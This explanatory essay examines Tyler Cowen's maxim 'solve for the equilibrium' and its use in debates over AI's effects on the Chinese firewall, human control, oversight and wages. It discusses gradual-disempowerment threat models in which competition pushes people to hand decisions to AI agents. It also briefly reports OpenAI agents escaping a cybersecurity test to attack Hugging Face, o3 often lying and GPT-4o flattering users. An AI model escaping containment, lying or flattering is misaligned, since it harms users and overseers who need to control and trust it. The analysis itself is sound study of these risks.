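# "Solve for the Equilibrium": Tyler Cowen's Maxim and Its Use in Arguments About AI

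## What the maxim asks, and how Cowen and Tabarrok use it

"Solve for the equilibrium" is a recurring instruction on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog started in 2003 by Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both economists at George Mason University. An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing what they do, given what the others do. The instruction usually accompanies news of a change, such as a new law or gadget. The reader is supposed to work out what will happen once everyone has adjusted to the change, rather than stop at the first-order effect, which is the immediate result before anyone has adjusted.

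The usual explanations of the phrase come from people other than Cowen. Price (2022), interviewing Cowen for the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, listed it among the catchphrases of the blog Marginal Revolution and took it to mean working out where a situation will end up. The exact words were on the blog by November 2010, in *France outlaws discount pricing for eBooks* (2010). That post is unusual because it includes a numerical prediction. The equilibrium price of a bestseller, in print or as an eBook, would be below $10, though the post gives no date by which prices should reach that level.

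Marginal Revolution's search page, *Results for “solve for equilibrium”*, lists more than 200 posts, though some merely contain the words. One of the older posts uses a close variant of the phrase. Chess grandmaster John Nunn had suggested that a draw offer should stay open for ten moves. The post describes a hypothetical similar rule for currency traders and tells readers to solve for the "resulting" equilibrium. The slogan is mainly Cowen's, though Tabarrok also works out equilibria and tends to do it with algebra.

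### The procedure

Spelled out, the method has five steps.

1. Name the participants, including people who come into play only because of the change.
2. Write down what each of them wants and what each can do.
3. Work out how each responds to the change.
4. Work out how the others respond to those responses.
5. Keep going until nobody has a reason to move again.

Following people's adjustments one round further can reverse the answer. In one thought experiment on Marginal Revolution, friends can read each other's thoughts, with some noise. People grow thicker skins. Then some adapt further by deliberately thinking every nasty thought they can at the start of a friendship, so that a stray one later reveals nothing new. If listeners then learn to judge a thought against how common such thoughts are, the deliberate nastiness looks suspicious, the nicer people give it up, and thoughts become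 informative again.

Brendan Wallace once asked Cowen what to do about misinformation on Facebook. *What's next to a cash register?*, a blog post from The Waiter's Pad, presents Cowen's answer as a case of solving for the equilibrium. The change under discussion is heavy regulation, and the participants are the regulator, Facebook, the users who want the forbidden material, and anyone who might set up a website. Cowen grants that regulation will look pretty good in the short run, because people will find the material harder to reach. Over the medium term, though, other websites will appear. Cowen imagines one called "all the really good stuff you can't get on Facebook" and expects it to be very popular. He therefore favours something close to the status quo.

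Cowen's argument shows convincingly that a crackdown will send some of the audience to fringe websites, but it is weaker on how many people will move. He needs an estimate of that number and offers only a guess. Seeking out a video on a fringe website is different from coming across it while scrolling through family photographs, and if only a small part of the audience moves, the regulator may reasonably count the crackdown as a success.

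In the Facebook answer, the regulator also takes no further action, though nothing in the story prevents a government from extending its rules to the new website. *Cult of equilibrium*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects more generally that people who use the phrase assume one action and then let the system settle with no further interventions, and real systems seldom work like that. A decent reply is to count the regulator as a participant and treat its later interventions as moves in the game, but the Facebook answer doesn't do this.

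### What a full solution contains

In one Marginal Revolution post, by contrast, the author solves an equilibrium completely. The author is evidently Tabarrok, since he claims the "dominant assurance contract", which Tabarrok invented, as his own. The post is about a public good, such as a park that people enjoy whether or not they paid for it. Two people value a quantity *g* of it at 70*g* − *g*²/2 and 40*g* − *g*², and each unit costs 80. An extra unit is therefore worth 70 − *g* to one person and 40 − 2*g* to the other. Neither figure reaches 80, so neither person pays and nobody builds the park. But the combined value of an extra unit starts at 110 and falls to 80 when 110 − 3*g* = 80, so the best quantity for the pair is *g* = 10.

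Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to reach that supply without anyone knowing the two people's preferences. A sponsor, such as the government, tops up voluntary contributions *c*₁ and *c*₂ (measured in units of the good) until the total supply is (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂)². Under that rule, the two people contribute 45/8 and 5/8, and the sponsor adds 15/4, for a total supply of 10.

These contributions are an equilibrium because neither giver gains by giving more or less. If the bigger giver contributes a little more, supply rises by 4/3 of the extra amount. Each extra unit of supply is worth 60 to that person, so each extra unit contributed brings a benefit of 80, which equals its cost. For the smaller giver, supply rises by 4 times the extra amount and each extra unit of supply is worth 20, so the benefit is again 80. Even here, Tabarrok cautions that people may have trouble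 finding the equilibrium, because each has to take account of what the other does, and that they may collude.

Few of the situations on the blog allow that sort of precision. Still, anyone who claims to have solved for the equilibrium should tell the reader who the participants are, what options they have, how fast they adjust, and why they would end up at that equilibrium when others are possible.

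Even a professional economist can easily get the participants and options wrong. In another post on Marginal Revolution, an economist offers his children, aged nine and twelve, a prisoner's dilemma for cash. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. In the textbook equilibrium, both cheat. The children kept cooperating because the money came from their father, who had forgotten to count himself as a participant. When he raised the reward for cheating, one child cheated, the other cooperated, and they split the proceeds, which he had not listed as an option.

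Another difficulty is how quickly people adjust. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, Marginal Revolution ran a report under the headline that the vaccine makers "have solved for the equilibrium". In earlier epidemics, drug companies had dropped everything to help when governments asked. By then, GSK had decided not to go on helping in the same way, and Sanofi Pasteur thought its work on Zika had only hurt its reputation. The harm from the old policy appeared only in the next emergency. Some planners feared that without such companies there would be no emergency vaccines at all, but later posts listed by Marginal Revolution discuss Covid vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. A few firms' reluctance did not bind the others, and a global pandemic is a much bigger market than Zika.

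### More than one resting point

Even when the participants, options and timing are all clear, a situation can have multiple equilibria, meaning more than one possible resting point, so incentives alone do not determine the outcome. The standard example is the bank run, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled in 1983 and Marginal Revolution explained when the two won the Nobel prize in economics.

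A bank lends money out for long periods but lets its depositors withdraw at any time. This works because depositors rarely all want their money on the same day. If they do, the bank has to sell its loans quickly, at a bad price. Suppose 100 people have deposited $100 each, a rushed sale of the loans would raise only $7,000, and the bank serves people in the order they arrive. A depositor who expects the other 99 to leave their money in the bank does best to leave it there too and collect the interest. If the same depositor expects the others to run, it is better to run too, because the first 70 people in the queue will be paid in full and the rest will get nothing.

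Both outcomes are equilibria. The bank is solvent in each, the depositors are the same people with the same wishes, and the only difference is what they expect of one another. A run can happen because people expect a run. Deposit insurance helps by changing the payoffs: if the government guarantees the deposits, nobody has a reason to hurry to the front of the queue. (It also gives banks a reason to take bigger risks, since depositors stop worrying about them.)

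So "solve for the equilibrium" sometimes has no single answer. In an older Marginal Revolution post on computer simulations of economic agents, the author rightly argues that when a model has many equilibria, we should conclude that many different things can happen. He or she distrusts attempts to identify the most likely equilibrium by adding more specific assumptions.

The maxim also raises the question of whether anything in the world is ever at rest. A former student recalled Cowen saying that markets are always, sometimes, or never in equilibrium, and that "always" and "never" are closer to each other than either is to "sometimes". Cowen (2014), in *Equilibrium vs. disequilibrium?*, confirmed the remark and called it a Quinean point, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence tests our beliefs together rather than one at a time. On a natural reading, "always" and "never"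 are both choices about how to describe the world, and an economist can make either fit by adjusting the rest of the description, whereas "sometimes" requires a way to tell when markets are in equilibrium.

Perhaps because of all this, a large share of the posts pose the question without answering it. Marginal Revolution quotes reports about a 3D-printed suicide capsule in Switzerland and a Haitian gang holding the country's main fuel terminal for a $50 million ransom, and leaves readers to work out the equilibrium in both cases. The blog also lists seven possible explanations for why public health experts criticised neither Britain for resuming its AstraZeneca trial nor America for keeping its own on hold, and asks readers to choose. This is fine as a classroom exercise, but it offers no forecast that could turn out wrong.

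### Cowen on AI

Cowen commits himself to more when he uses the phrase about AI. After Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot was sentient, Cowen predicted in a Bloomberg column that many people would treat AI systems as oracles whether or not the systems had minds, and that the debate would then be over which oracle to heed. Marginal Revolution reproduces part of the column.

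In a more detailed 2023 column, Cowen thought that within two years a person might tell an AI system which topics interested them and get back a personal digest of Twitter. Websites would survive, but people would reach them through the AI. Blogs had come first, then people had started finding blog posts through Twitter and Facebook, and now they would find what was on Twitter and Facebook through AI. Writers would respond by learning to promote themselves to the AI. On the blog, Cowen added, "solve for the whole equilibrium!"

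That covers the readers' adjustment and the writers' first response. Later rounds are harder to work out. If readers stop visiting a website, its owner loses the advertising revenue that paid for the writing, and may block the AI company, charge it, or give up publishing. Each response leaves the AI with a different supply of material to summarise.

Cowen's boldest prediction concerns China's Great Firewall, the system of filters and blocks with which the government controls what its citizens can reach online. In 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, Fang Bingxing, widely considered the Firewall's chief designer, warned that chatbots could enclose people in an "information cocoon". Marginal Revolution reported the warning under a headline saying that the Firewall would collapse. Cowen argued that language models are useful enough to make Chinese users seek out the best ones, that China will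 not be censoring those, and that good models may soon be trainable on a single graphics chip and small enough for a phone. He then told readers to solve for the *political* equilibrium.

A Chinese user's incentive to get over the Firewall would depend on how much better the best foreign model is than the best Chinese one, rather than on how useful language models are in general. Stronger Chinese models would reduce that incentive. Cowen partly acknowledged this when he added that people outside China might want the Chinese model. If a Chinese developer has one of the best systems, the claim that the best systems escape Chinese censorship is also doubtful.

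The stronger argument is that a model can run on a phone, where its owner can question it without sending any traffic for the Firewall to inspect. Training on one chip is irrelevant here, since users only have to copy the model and run it. But a model on a phone contains only information from its training. It does not unblock a foreign newspaper or let anyone post on a foreign social network. The Firewall could therefore fail to keep out a lot of information about history and politics and still do most of its everyday blocking.

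The outcome depends on the political step, which Cowen left to the reader. Beijing can license domestic models, punish people for possessing foreign ones, or tolerate some leakage in exchange for a productive technology. The word "collapsing" fits only if every response available to the state fails or does it more harm than good, and Cowen gave no argument for that. The prediction is also weak because it has no date, so a Firewall that is still standing does not strictly refute it.

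### Does this way of reasoning have a future?

Cowen has lately become doubtful about the tradition behind the maxim. Cowen (2026), *The Marginal Revolution*, is a history of marginalism, the idea from the 1870s that value depends on what one more unit is worth to someone, given how much they already have. The blog is named after the rise of this idea. In the book's last chapter, Cowen predicts that in less than 20 years economists will regard marginalism as a historical curiosity. He thinks price theory is declining along with it. Price theory is the habit of tackling hard problems with basic economic concepts that a person can hold in mind and explain to an outsider, and solving for the equilibrium on a blog is a casual form of it. Brian Albrecht called the chapter a eulogy in *Price theory. RIP?* (Economic Forces, 2026).

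Some of Cowen's evidence is about economists, and it shows that the skill is out of fashion but not that it fails. The share of theoretical papers in three leading journals fell by 31.6 percentage points between 1963 and 2011. Well over half the time, job candidates from top graduate programmes cannot give him a really good answer to a price theory question.

Finance is the more worrying case. In the 1960s economists worked out what asset prices should look like once all investors had adjusted: because people dislike risk, they demand a higher return for holding assets that rise and fall with the market as a whole. This equilibrium had clear participants, an obvious motive and excellent data. But in 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found that the model's central measure of risk did not explain expected returns. Researchers have since turned to machine learning, and Cowen cites one model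 with 360,000 explanatory factors that cuts pricing errors by 54.8 percent relative to a classic model with six. Nobody can reason intuitively about 360,000 factors, and Cowen suspects that our economic intuitions may never have been very strong.

Lynne Kiesling, an economist who works on institutions, thinks Cowen draws the wrong conclusion. In Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*, Kiesling concedes that the link between verbal intuition and empirical work is under strain. But she argues that people will still face trade-offs and scarcity, and that AI only changes which ones are important. If AI makes coding and literature searches easy, judgment about what is worth studying becomes scarce, and working that out takes the reasoning that Cowen treats as obsolete.

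Cowen and Kiesling are partly discussing different things, since Cowen's subject is what researchers at the frontier do and Kiesling's is what governs behaviour. For informal reasoning, the useful question is where machine learning has an advantage. Cowen says finance went first partly because its data are so good. Many of the questions on the blog have no such data, though simulation might fill the gap. Cowen is excited about work by Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton, who have language models play the seller and the bidders in an auction and then vary the conditions, which comes close to automating the five steps. The older Marginal Revolution post about simulated agents had dismissed that whole approach because its outputs depend on its inputs.

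Kiesling's essay is a fair example of the informal method. AI makes papers easy to write, so submissions multiply, and the editors and reviewers who can filter them become more valuable. AI also takes over the small tasks on which graduate students used to learn, so the profession may produce more now but lose some of the judgment it will need later. There is no record of earlier AI shocks to economics for a machine to learn from, so there are few alternatives to this kind of reasoning. There is also no long record of outcomes, like the one finance had in 1992, that someone could use to discover that a persuasive equilibrium was wrong.

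## Mowshowitz's argument that competition removes humans from control

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter of mostly long weekly reviews of AI news. He has also been a professional trader, a game designer and competitor, and a startup founder, according to his biography on the Clearer Thinking podcast's site. In all of those jobs, a good move can stop working once other people respond to it. He reasons about AI much as Cowen reasons about Facebook, but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion.

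Mowshowitz makes his main argument about AI without using Cowen's maxim. He does write in *Levels of Friction* that people can be very slow to "adjust and solve for the equilibrium", but he is describing how people keep respecting a rule for a while after the authorities stop punishing violations, and then often stop quite suddenly. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses the word "equilibrium" but not the maxim. Even after developers have learned to make AI obey, he thinks, people will still have to establish an equilibrium in which AI is far more capable than humans but humans keep effective control. He knows of no good proposal for one.

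### When AI makes a costly action cheap

Mowshowitz's reasoning is easier to check on a small scale. He ranks actions by how hard they are to do. Level 0 actions happen by default, level 1 actions are legal and easy, and level 2 actions are available but annoying. The scale goes up to level 6, for the physically impossible. Current AI mostly moves tasks from level 2 to level 1 or 0. He generally likes this because it spares people tedious work such as paperwork, but it causes problems when someone else was relying on a task being annoying.

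Applying for a job used to be tedious enough that most people applied for fewer jobs than they should have, so an employer could advertise a post and read every application. Once AI writes the applications, each applicant does better by sending many more, whatever the others do. Part of the burden falls on recruiters, who have to read them. This is an externality, an effect of a decision on someone other than the person making it. Mowshowitz thinks applying through a public portal is already close to useless in software, and he expects other industries to follow.

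Fortune (2025) found recruiters in a similar position. They were overwhelmed by applications, candidates were trying to trick the AI filters employers had installed, and some companies were advertising "ghost jobs". Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse, could not remember another time when both sides were unhappy. Greenhouse polled 1,200 American job seekers, and only 8 percent thought AI screening made hiring fairer. The poll measured opinions and was run by a company in the business, so it is weak evidence of who gets hired. But the sequence of events fits the argument, and it has clearly not reached an equilibrium, since everyone involved still has reasons to change what they do.

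Mowshowitz proposes restoring some friction. He prefers a fee to a chore because someone receives the fee, while the time spent on a chore is lost. He concedes that charging people to apply for a job may be socially unacceptable. Employers could rely on personal referrals instead, but that would be hard on applicants without connections.

Lawsuits are his more alarming example. Many legal threats are empty today because suing is slow and expensive. If AI drafts the filings, the threats become credible, people find new strategies for using them, and the courts may be overwhelmed. He thinks defendants' own use of AI will help only partly, but he doesn't explain why. Courts can raise filing fees or penalise frivolous suits, so judges and legislators could probably handle this problem, if slowly.

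In each of these cases, the people who run the institution notice the damage and can repair it. Mowshowitz's larger argument is similar, but in it AI makes it easy to do without people altogether. If employers and governments treat people decently partly because people are so hard to replace, then those who would have to repair the damage are the ones losing their leverage.

### The delegation argument

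The larger argument is about AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act in the world with little supervision. Delegation means handing decisions to an AI agent instead of keeping a person in charge of each one. Mowshowitz supposes that developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and that access to AI is widespread. His argument from there has five steps.

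1. Everyone has a highly capable AI that obeys its user. Companies and governments have more powerful ones.
2. An AI agent with a goal and the freedom to act outperforms one that waits for human approval.
3. People and organisations that keep humans in the loop therefore lose to those that don't.
4. Decisions and resources pass to AI agents.
5. Institutions that served people because they needed them stop doing so.

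Two trading firms might have identical AI agents, each of which finds 1,000 worthwhile deals a day. One firm requires a manager to approve every deal, and the manager can review only 50 a day. The other lets its agent trade without approval. Unless many of the unchecked deals turn out badly, the second firm makes far more money. The first firm's owners then tell the manager to review only the biggest deals, and later only the monthly totals. The manager loses control without anyone seizing it, through decisions that each made sense for the owners. Once both firms have delegated, neither gains by being the only one to restore the manager's checks, so the result is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense.

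Mowshowitz argues that people lose control because they have good reason to give AIs broad instructions and then not interfere. He stresses that this can happen even if the AIs do as they are told, as when an agent told to make money does so. The argument does not require them to be misaligned, misunderstand their instructions, revolt, or collude.

Mowshowitz thinks this argument applies to governments and individuals as much as to firms. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he discusses a proposal that rival states deter one another from building superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) by threatening sabotage. He points out that anyone whose competitors deploy superintelligence may have to deploy it too or lose. If humans have the formal right to decide but cannot exercise it in practice, he considers them to have already lost control.

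### Why institutions might stop serving people

Mowshowitz had been making versions of this argument, with little success by his own account, before Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any revolt by AI. The paper mainly adds an explanation of why the argument's last step, about institutions, should follow from the others.

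Kulveit and colleagues observe that states, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so those in charge have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative. If AI does the work, those in charge no longer have to do this, and people's votes and purchases have less influence too. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Firms that gain by replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Where incentives already reward something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

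"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that humans' loss of control could become permanent and end in extinction, because keeping humanity alive and well takes a lot of resources. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of control.

Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this but puts less weight on taxes. He thinks rulers are restrained because people can strike, rebel or not turn up for work, and even dictators have needed people to produce and fight.

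There is some rough evidence on whether institutions serve people only when they need those people's work. Several governments that live on oil are authoritarian, as the thesis implies. Norway has plenty of oil money and treats its citizens well, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions built while people had leverage can survive the loss of some of it. Democracies also pay pensioners large sums although most have stopped working, which the thesis does not easily explain. Pensioners vote, however, and younger voters expect to grow old. Both examples come from countries whose governments still need most adults to work, so they are weak evidence about a country where almost nobody's work is worth paying for.

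### Cowen's reply

Cowen responded to the paper in February 2025 in a Marginal Revolution post titled *Gradual Empowerment?*. He called it one of the smarter arguments he had seen but said he was very far from convinced. He asked when humans were ever in control to begin with, a point he said the economist Robin Hanson had realized some years earlier. Hanson was still worried, and Cowen supposed that Hanson was right to be. Cowen also expected ownership to spread, since people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek cheaply.

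Cowen also argues that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, with or without AI. Yet societies hardly ever unite to strip one person of everything, which he attributes to a lack of collusion. AIs in China and America seem unlikely to collude with each other, and he suspects that a serious attempt to model worldwide collusion would support him. He therefore considers "checks and balances forever" the more likely equilibrium.

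Mowshowitz replied that Cowen had responded to an argument the paper does not make. The paper does not assume that AIs will collude, and as one of Mowshowitz's readers noticed, the word "collusion" does not appear in it. Mowshowitz is right, and this matters because competition among AIs drives people to delegate to them. Showing that AIs will compete rather than collude removes the threat of collusion, but not the threat that humans will lose control through delegation.

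Mowshowitz mostly accepts Cowen's description of how much control humans have had, but draws the opposite lesson from it. No committee ran the world, but human preferences, unequally weighted, did most to shape it, and people could replace a system that failed them badly enough. If things went well because of the incentives and not because anyone was in charge, people should fear a change in the incentives. Cowen's example of a lone individual has the same problem. That person is safe because laws protect everyone, and millions of people who do have some leverage support those laws. The example gives little guidance about a world in which none of them has any leverage.

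Their disagreement about ownership is harder to settle. Mowshowitz asserts that many AIs will soon have no owner in control of them because many people will choose to set them free. He offers little evidence beyond suggesting that economists look at the history of slavery. It is easier to believe a more modest version of the claim, in which owners keep legal title but stop making the decisions.

Many people already own assets without controlling them. Someone with shares in an index fund decides almost nothing about the companies in it but still collects the dividends, because courts enforce the right to them. The fourth step of the argument therefore treats losing control and losing income as the same thing. Decisions can pass to AI agents while the income from them stays with people. People would lose the income too only if courts and governments stopped enforcing human property rights,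 and that depends on the claim about institutions.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rival account of who would hold power after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money. The essay argues that when AI replaces labour, those who already hold power become more effective and more entrenched, and society has less incentive to care about everyone else. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' point about weakening incentives, but it fits poorly with a future in which humans as a whole lose out to AI, because some humans might keep power for a long time.

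### The cost of oversight

Few organisations have to choose between approving every step an agent takes and not supervising it. A firm can cap what its agent may spend, audit a random sample of its work, and keep human approval for the few decisions that nobody could undo. If those are one decision in a hundred, the firm loses very little speed. The claim that a free agent outperforms a supervised one sounds less obvious under this kind of supervision than when the supervisor approves every step.

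Checking AI agents may also become people's main work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by researchers at MIT, Washington University and UCLA, concludes that our ability to control and benefit from a machine-run economy will depend on putting human effort into monitoring and verifying AI agents (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 447*). On this account, oversight is productive work, and a firm that drops it loses something valuable.

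Whether a firm keeps paying for human checks depends on who bears the cost of mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 goes wrong and does $50,000 of damage, and a human check costs $20 and catches the error. The expected damage is $50 per action, so checking is worthwhile. But if outsiders bear $40,000 of the damage, the firm's expected loss is $10 per action, and it will skip the check.

Liability law can fix that, because full liability would restore the $50 in the example and the firm would go back to checking. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz argued for making developers strictly liable, perhaps criminally, when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent.

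It would do so only while the agent made enough mistakes. If errors fall to one in 10,000, the expected damage is $5, and even a fully liable firm will save the $20. Liability therefore keeps humans in the loop mainly while AI is unreliable, but Mowshowitz's argument is about AI that works. People also can't easily sue over a gradual loss of influence to agents that have broken no law.

Agents have not yet reached that level of reliability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz was surprised that the test environment had internet access and that nobody looked at it for a week. The episode supports his view that people will leave powerful agents unattended. But delegation also went badly for the organisation that tried it, and if such failures are common and expensive, firms have a selfish reason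 to keep people watching the agents.

His evidence that buyers will not insist on good behaviour comes from two OpenAI models. GPT-4o flattered its users, and some of them still demand its return. The reasoning model o3 often lied, but people used it anyway because it was the smartest available. But using a dishonest chatbot is very different from handing over a company, because the user can check the chatbot's answers and stop using it at any time. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he also said that buyers do want reliability, which partly explains Anthropic's success, but that they want capability more.

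### Slack, and taking decisions back

An organization can lose to a competitor and still survive. Governments rarely disappear, and a firm with a 10 percent profit margin can stay in business with costs 5 percent above its rival's. Mowshowitz himself thinks that today's institutions have so much surplus that they can survive even while doing a terrible job. He expects AI to make competition much fiercer, but how much of that surplus competition uses up depends on how large the advantage of delegating to AI is, and he gives no estimate.

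Slack does less to preserve people's share of the economy. If the part that humans run grows at 3 percent a year and the delegated part grows at 10 percent, and the two start out equal, the delegated part will be about ten times as large after 35 years, even though the human-run part will have nearly tripled. People in the human-run part would be richer but much less important, and their safety would depend on whether the larger part left them alone. Mowshowitz doubts that it would, because humans use physical resources that AI agents would have other uses for.

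Because the AI is assumed to obey its user, an owner could take decisions back by telling it to stop. But an owner who did this alone would lose to the others. If all the owners did it together, none would fall behind, and governments have imposed rules on all competitors before, for instance on working hours. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar rules for AI, including a progressive tax on revenue from AI, mandatory human oversight of key decisions, and limits on AI ownership of assets.

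Mowshowitz supports the tax but thinks the oversight rules would be expensive and very hard to enforce across borders. An AI could hire a human to sign for it. The official overseers might not understand what they were approving, and might lose their jobs if they slowed things down. These are good objections to a weak rule, but they don't show that rules are hopeless, since a government could start with areas where it controls entry, such as courts, banking or its own army. Delay would make delegation harder to reverse, though. After ten years, a firm may no longer employ anyone who could do the work, and nobody could recall an agent that has its own money and no owner.

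Mowshowitz also thinks that the point of no return may come well before any visible disaster. He quotes the researcher David Dalrymple (Davidad), who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away, and he finds the first estimate plausible. He allows that the point may already have passed with the release of DeepSeek's r1 model. This part of the argument is very hard to test, because ordinary life would look much the same before and after that point.

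### Whom a balance among AIs would protect

Cowen's "checks and balances" could still work without any assumption about collusion. If every person has an obedient AI, each of us has a capable defender, and anyone who tries to take my house has to get past my AI. Small countries have survived among great powers partly because the great powers restrain one another.

Mowshowitz answers that checks and balances among humans do nothing for monkeys, which survive where people happen to want them to. The comparison is a little unfair, since monkeys didn't design us and have no legal property rights. But a balance protects only the parties to it, so Cowen needs to show that humans would remain parties. That requires AIs to go on acting for humans, and ordinary people's AIs to be strong enough to affect the balance. Mowshowitz expects companies and governments to have more powerful ones. Cowen's point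 about cheap clones partly answers this, since it suggests that good models will be widely available, but a copy of a model is not much use against an opponent with a thousand times the computing power.

### The 2026 restatement

By August 2026 Davidad's estimate of the chance of doom had fallen from around 70 percent to under 5 percent, because he thought that training models on written principles makes them good and that market feedback will push developers to train them this way. In The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz doubted that all developers would adopt the better method. He also argued that even a 95 percent chance of alignment would leave the chance of doom at 5 percent or more, because humans could still lose out in a world full of obedient superintelligences competing for resources.

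The chance of doom is the chance that alignment fails and this proves fatal, plus the chance that alignment succeeds and competition disempowers people anyway. If alignment has a 5 percent chance of failing and failure is always fatal, the first part is 5 percent. If competition among obedient AIs ends badly one time in five, the second part is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 percent, and the total is 24 percent. The second part is larger than the first whenever the chance of a bad outcome from competition exceeds about 5.3 percent. So the better alignment gets, the more the total depends on the delegation argument. The one-in-five figure is an assumption, and someone who shares Cowen's view of checks and balances could reasonably put the chance very low.

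Mowshowitz described one way humans could stay in control. If a single group controlled the most powerful AI, it would have no ruthless competitor to fear and could accept some inefficiency, such as letting humans decide some parts of life. But that group would then hold all that power. The wide ownership that Cowen finds reassuring avoids that concentration of power but brings back the competition. Mowshowitz finds both prospects terrifying and wants to slow AI development while people look for an alternative.

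## Where competition leads for jobs and wages

The simplest prediction about AI and work is that when AI learns to do a task, the people who did it for a living lose their jobs. That is a first-order effect, and employers, customers and workers then respond in ways that can create work or destroy more of it. Wages need a separate analysis from the delegation argument, which concerned who makes decisions, because people could lose control of decisions while keeping their jobs, or the reverse.

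### From a lost task to a lost job

Suppose AI halves the time a translation takes. An agency employs ten translators, wages are its only cost, and its rivals have the same software, so competition halves the price. If customers then order twice as many translations, the agency still needs ten translators. If they order three times as many, it needs fifteen, and if they order only 50% more, it needs seven or eight. The same technology can therefore raise or lower employment, depending on how strongly customers respond to the lower price.

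Some managers see plenty of unmet demand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes Michael Manos, chief technology officer at Dun & Bradstreet, who cut an eight-hour job to two hours and now expects 20 hours of work instead. If he means 20 hours at the old speed, that work now takes five hours, so output has risen two and a half times while the hours worked have fallen from eight to five.

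In farming, demand for food could not keep up with rising productivity. Farm labour fell from 30–40 percent of American workers to 2–5 percent, according to figures from the research firm Fundstrat, which Lichtenberg also reports. Former farm workers and their children found jobs in other industries, many of them new.

Mowshowitz thinks AI will follow this pattern for a while. He wrote *You Better Mechanize* about Mechanize, a startup whose founders want to automate the whole economy. When AI takes a job, he argues, people move to the "Next Job Up", one that was not quite worth doing before. This becomes a problem when AI can take the new job as soon as someone creates it.

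Two of the founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, had argued that jobs are hard to automate because they contain so many different tasks. Travel agents, for example, do much more than book flights. Mowshowitz replied that an AI that can do some of these tasks will probably soon do the others, and that employers don't need it to do them all anyway. If AI does 90 percent of the work at an agency with ten agents, nine lose their jobs, or eight if the agency doubles its output. He didn't mention that all ten would stay if output rose tenfold, as long as the last 10 percent remained human work.

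### A gain from trade, but how large a wage?

People might still have work even if AI were better at everything, because they could have a comparative advantage in some tasks. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other things to do it than others would. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, emphasizes that machines that are more productive at every task will not necessarily end up doing all of them.

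Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or plan 10 trips, while a person can write one report or plan one trip. The AI gives up ten reports for each trip it plans, and the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in trips. Both sides gain if the person plans a trip in exchange for five reports, however far ahead the AI is. The AI's owner gives up five reports for the trip instead of ten, and the person gets five reports for an hour that would have produced one.

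The trade does not guarantee a wage the person can live on. If an hour of the AI's time costs $10, competition among AI owners will push the price of a report down to 10 cents and a trip down to $1. Nobody will pay a person more than $1 to plan a trip, so the person earns at most $1 an hour. If the AI's time falls to $1 an hour, the person earns at most 10 cents. Cheap reports do little to help the person afford food and rent, especially if AI owners compete for the same land and energy.

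*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a world in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Some work that is not essential to growth may stay exclusively human. But wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed to replace the worker, meaning what those resources could earn in another use. That wage could be good if computing power stays scarce and valuable, but terrible if it becomes abundant.

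### When factories can make workers

It is hard to tell from standard economics whether AI labour will be expensive or cheap. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2025) sets out three familiar economic rules and argues that they cannot all be true of AGI.

- **Labour keeps its value.** When the population grows, people find new productive things to do, so wages do not stay down.
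- **Manufactured goods get cheaper.** When demand for a product grows, producers expand and learn, so its price does not stay up.
- **Growth is moderate.** The world economy does not grow by well over 100 percent a year.

AGI would be labour that factories can make. Byrnes asks what would happen to the price of the chips, electricity and remotely operated robots that it runs on. The price would stay high if AGI is like other labour, because there will always be more for it to do, but would fall if AGI is like other products, because manufacturers will keep making more of it. However, a high price gives manufacturers a reason to expand, and a low price gives entrepreneurs (including AI ones) a reason to find new uses. Either way, the amount of AI labour grows explosively, which breaks the rule about growth, and Byrnes would give up that rule.

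Byrnes said in reply to a comment that the system "has no equilibrium". In his account, supply and demand keep driving each other up until solar cells and factories cover the Earth, and the price at any moment depends on which is growing faster. Someone who solves for the equilibrium here will learn that the planet ends up crowded, but very little about wages along the way.

Another commenter noticed that the contradiction is less sharp than it looks, because "high" and "low" can be relative to different things. A chip's price can match the value of the work it does and still shrink as a share of a rapidly growing economy. The rule about labour also covers all labour, including work done by AIs. A third commenter pointed out that in an economy with 100 AIs for every person, unemployment could be only 1 percent even if every human were out of work.

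Some customers will always prefer a human singer or waiter, but Byrnes argues that such jobs mostly move money between people. If people also buy goods from AIs and sell them nothing, their combined wealth runs down unless they have income from capital, charity or the state, and people with enough of that income don't need the jobs.

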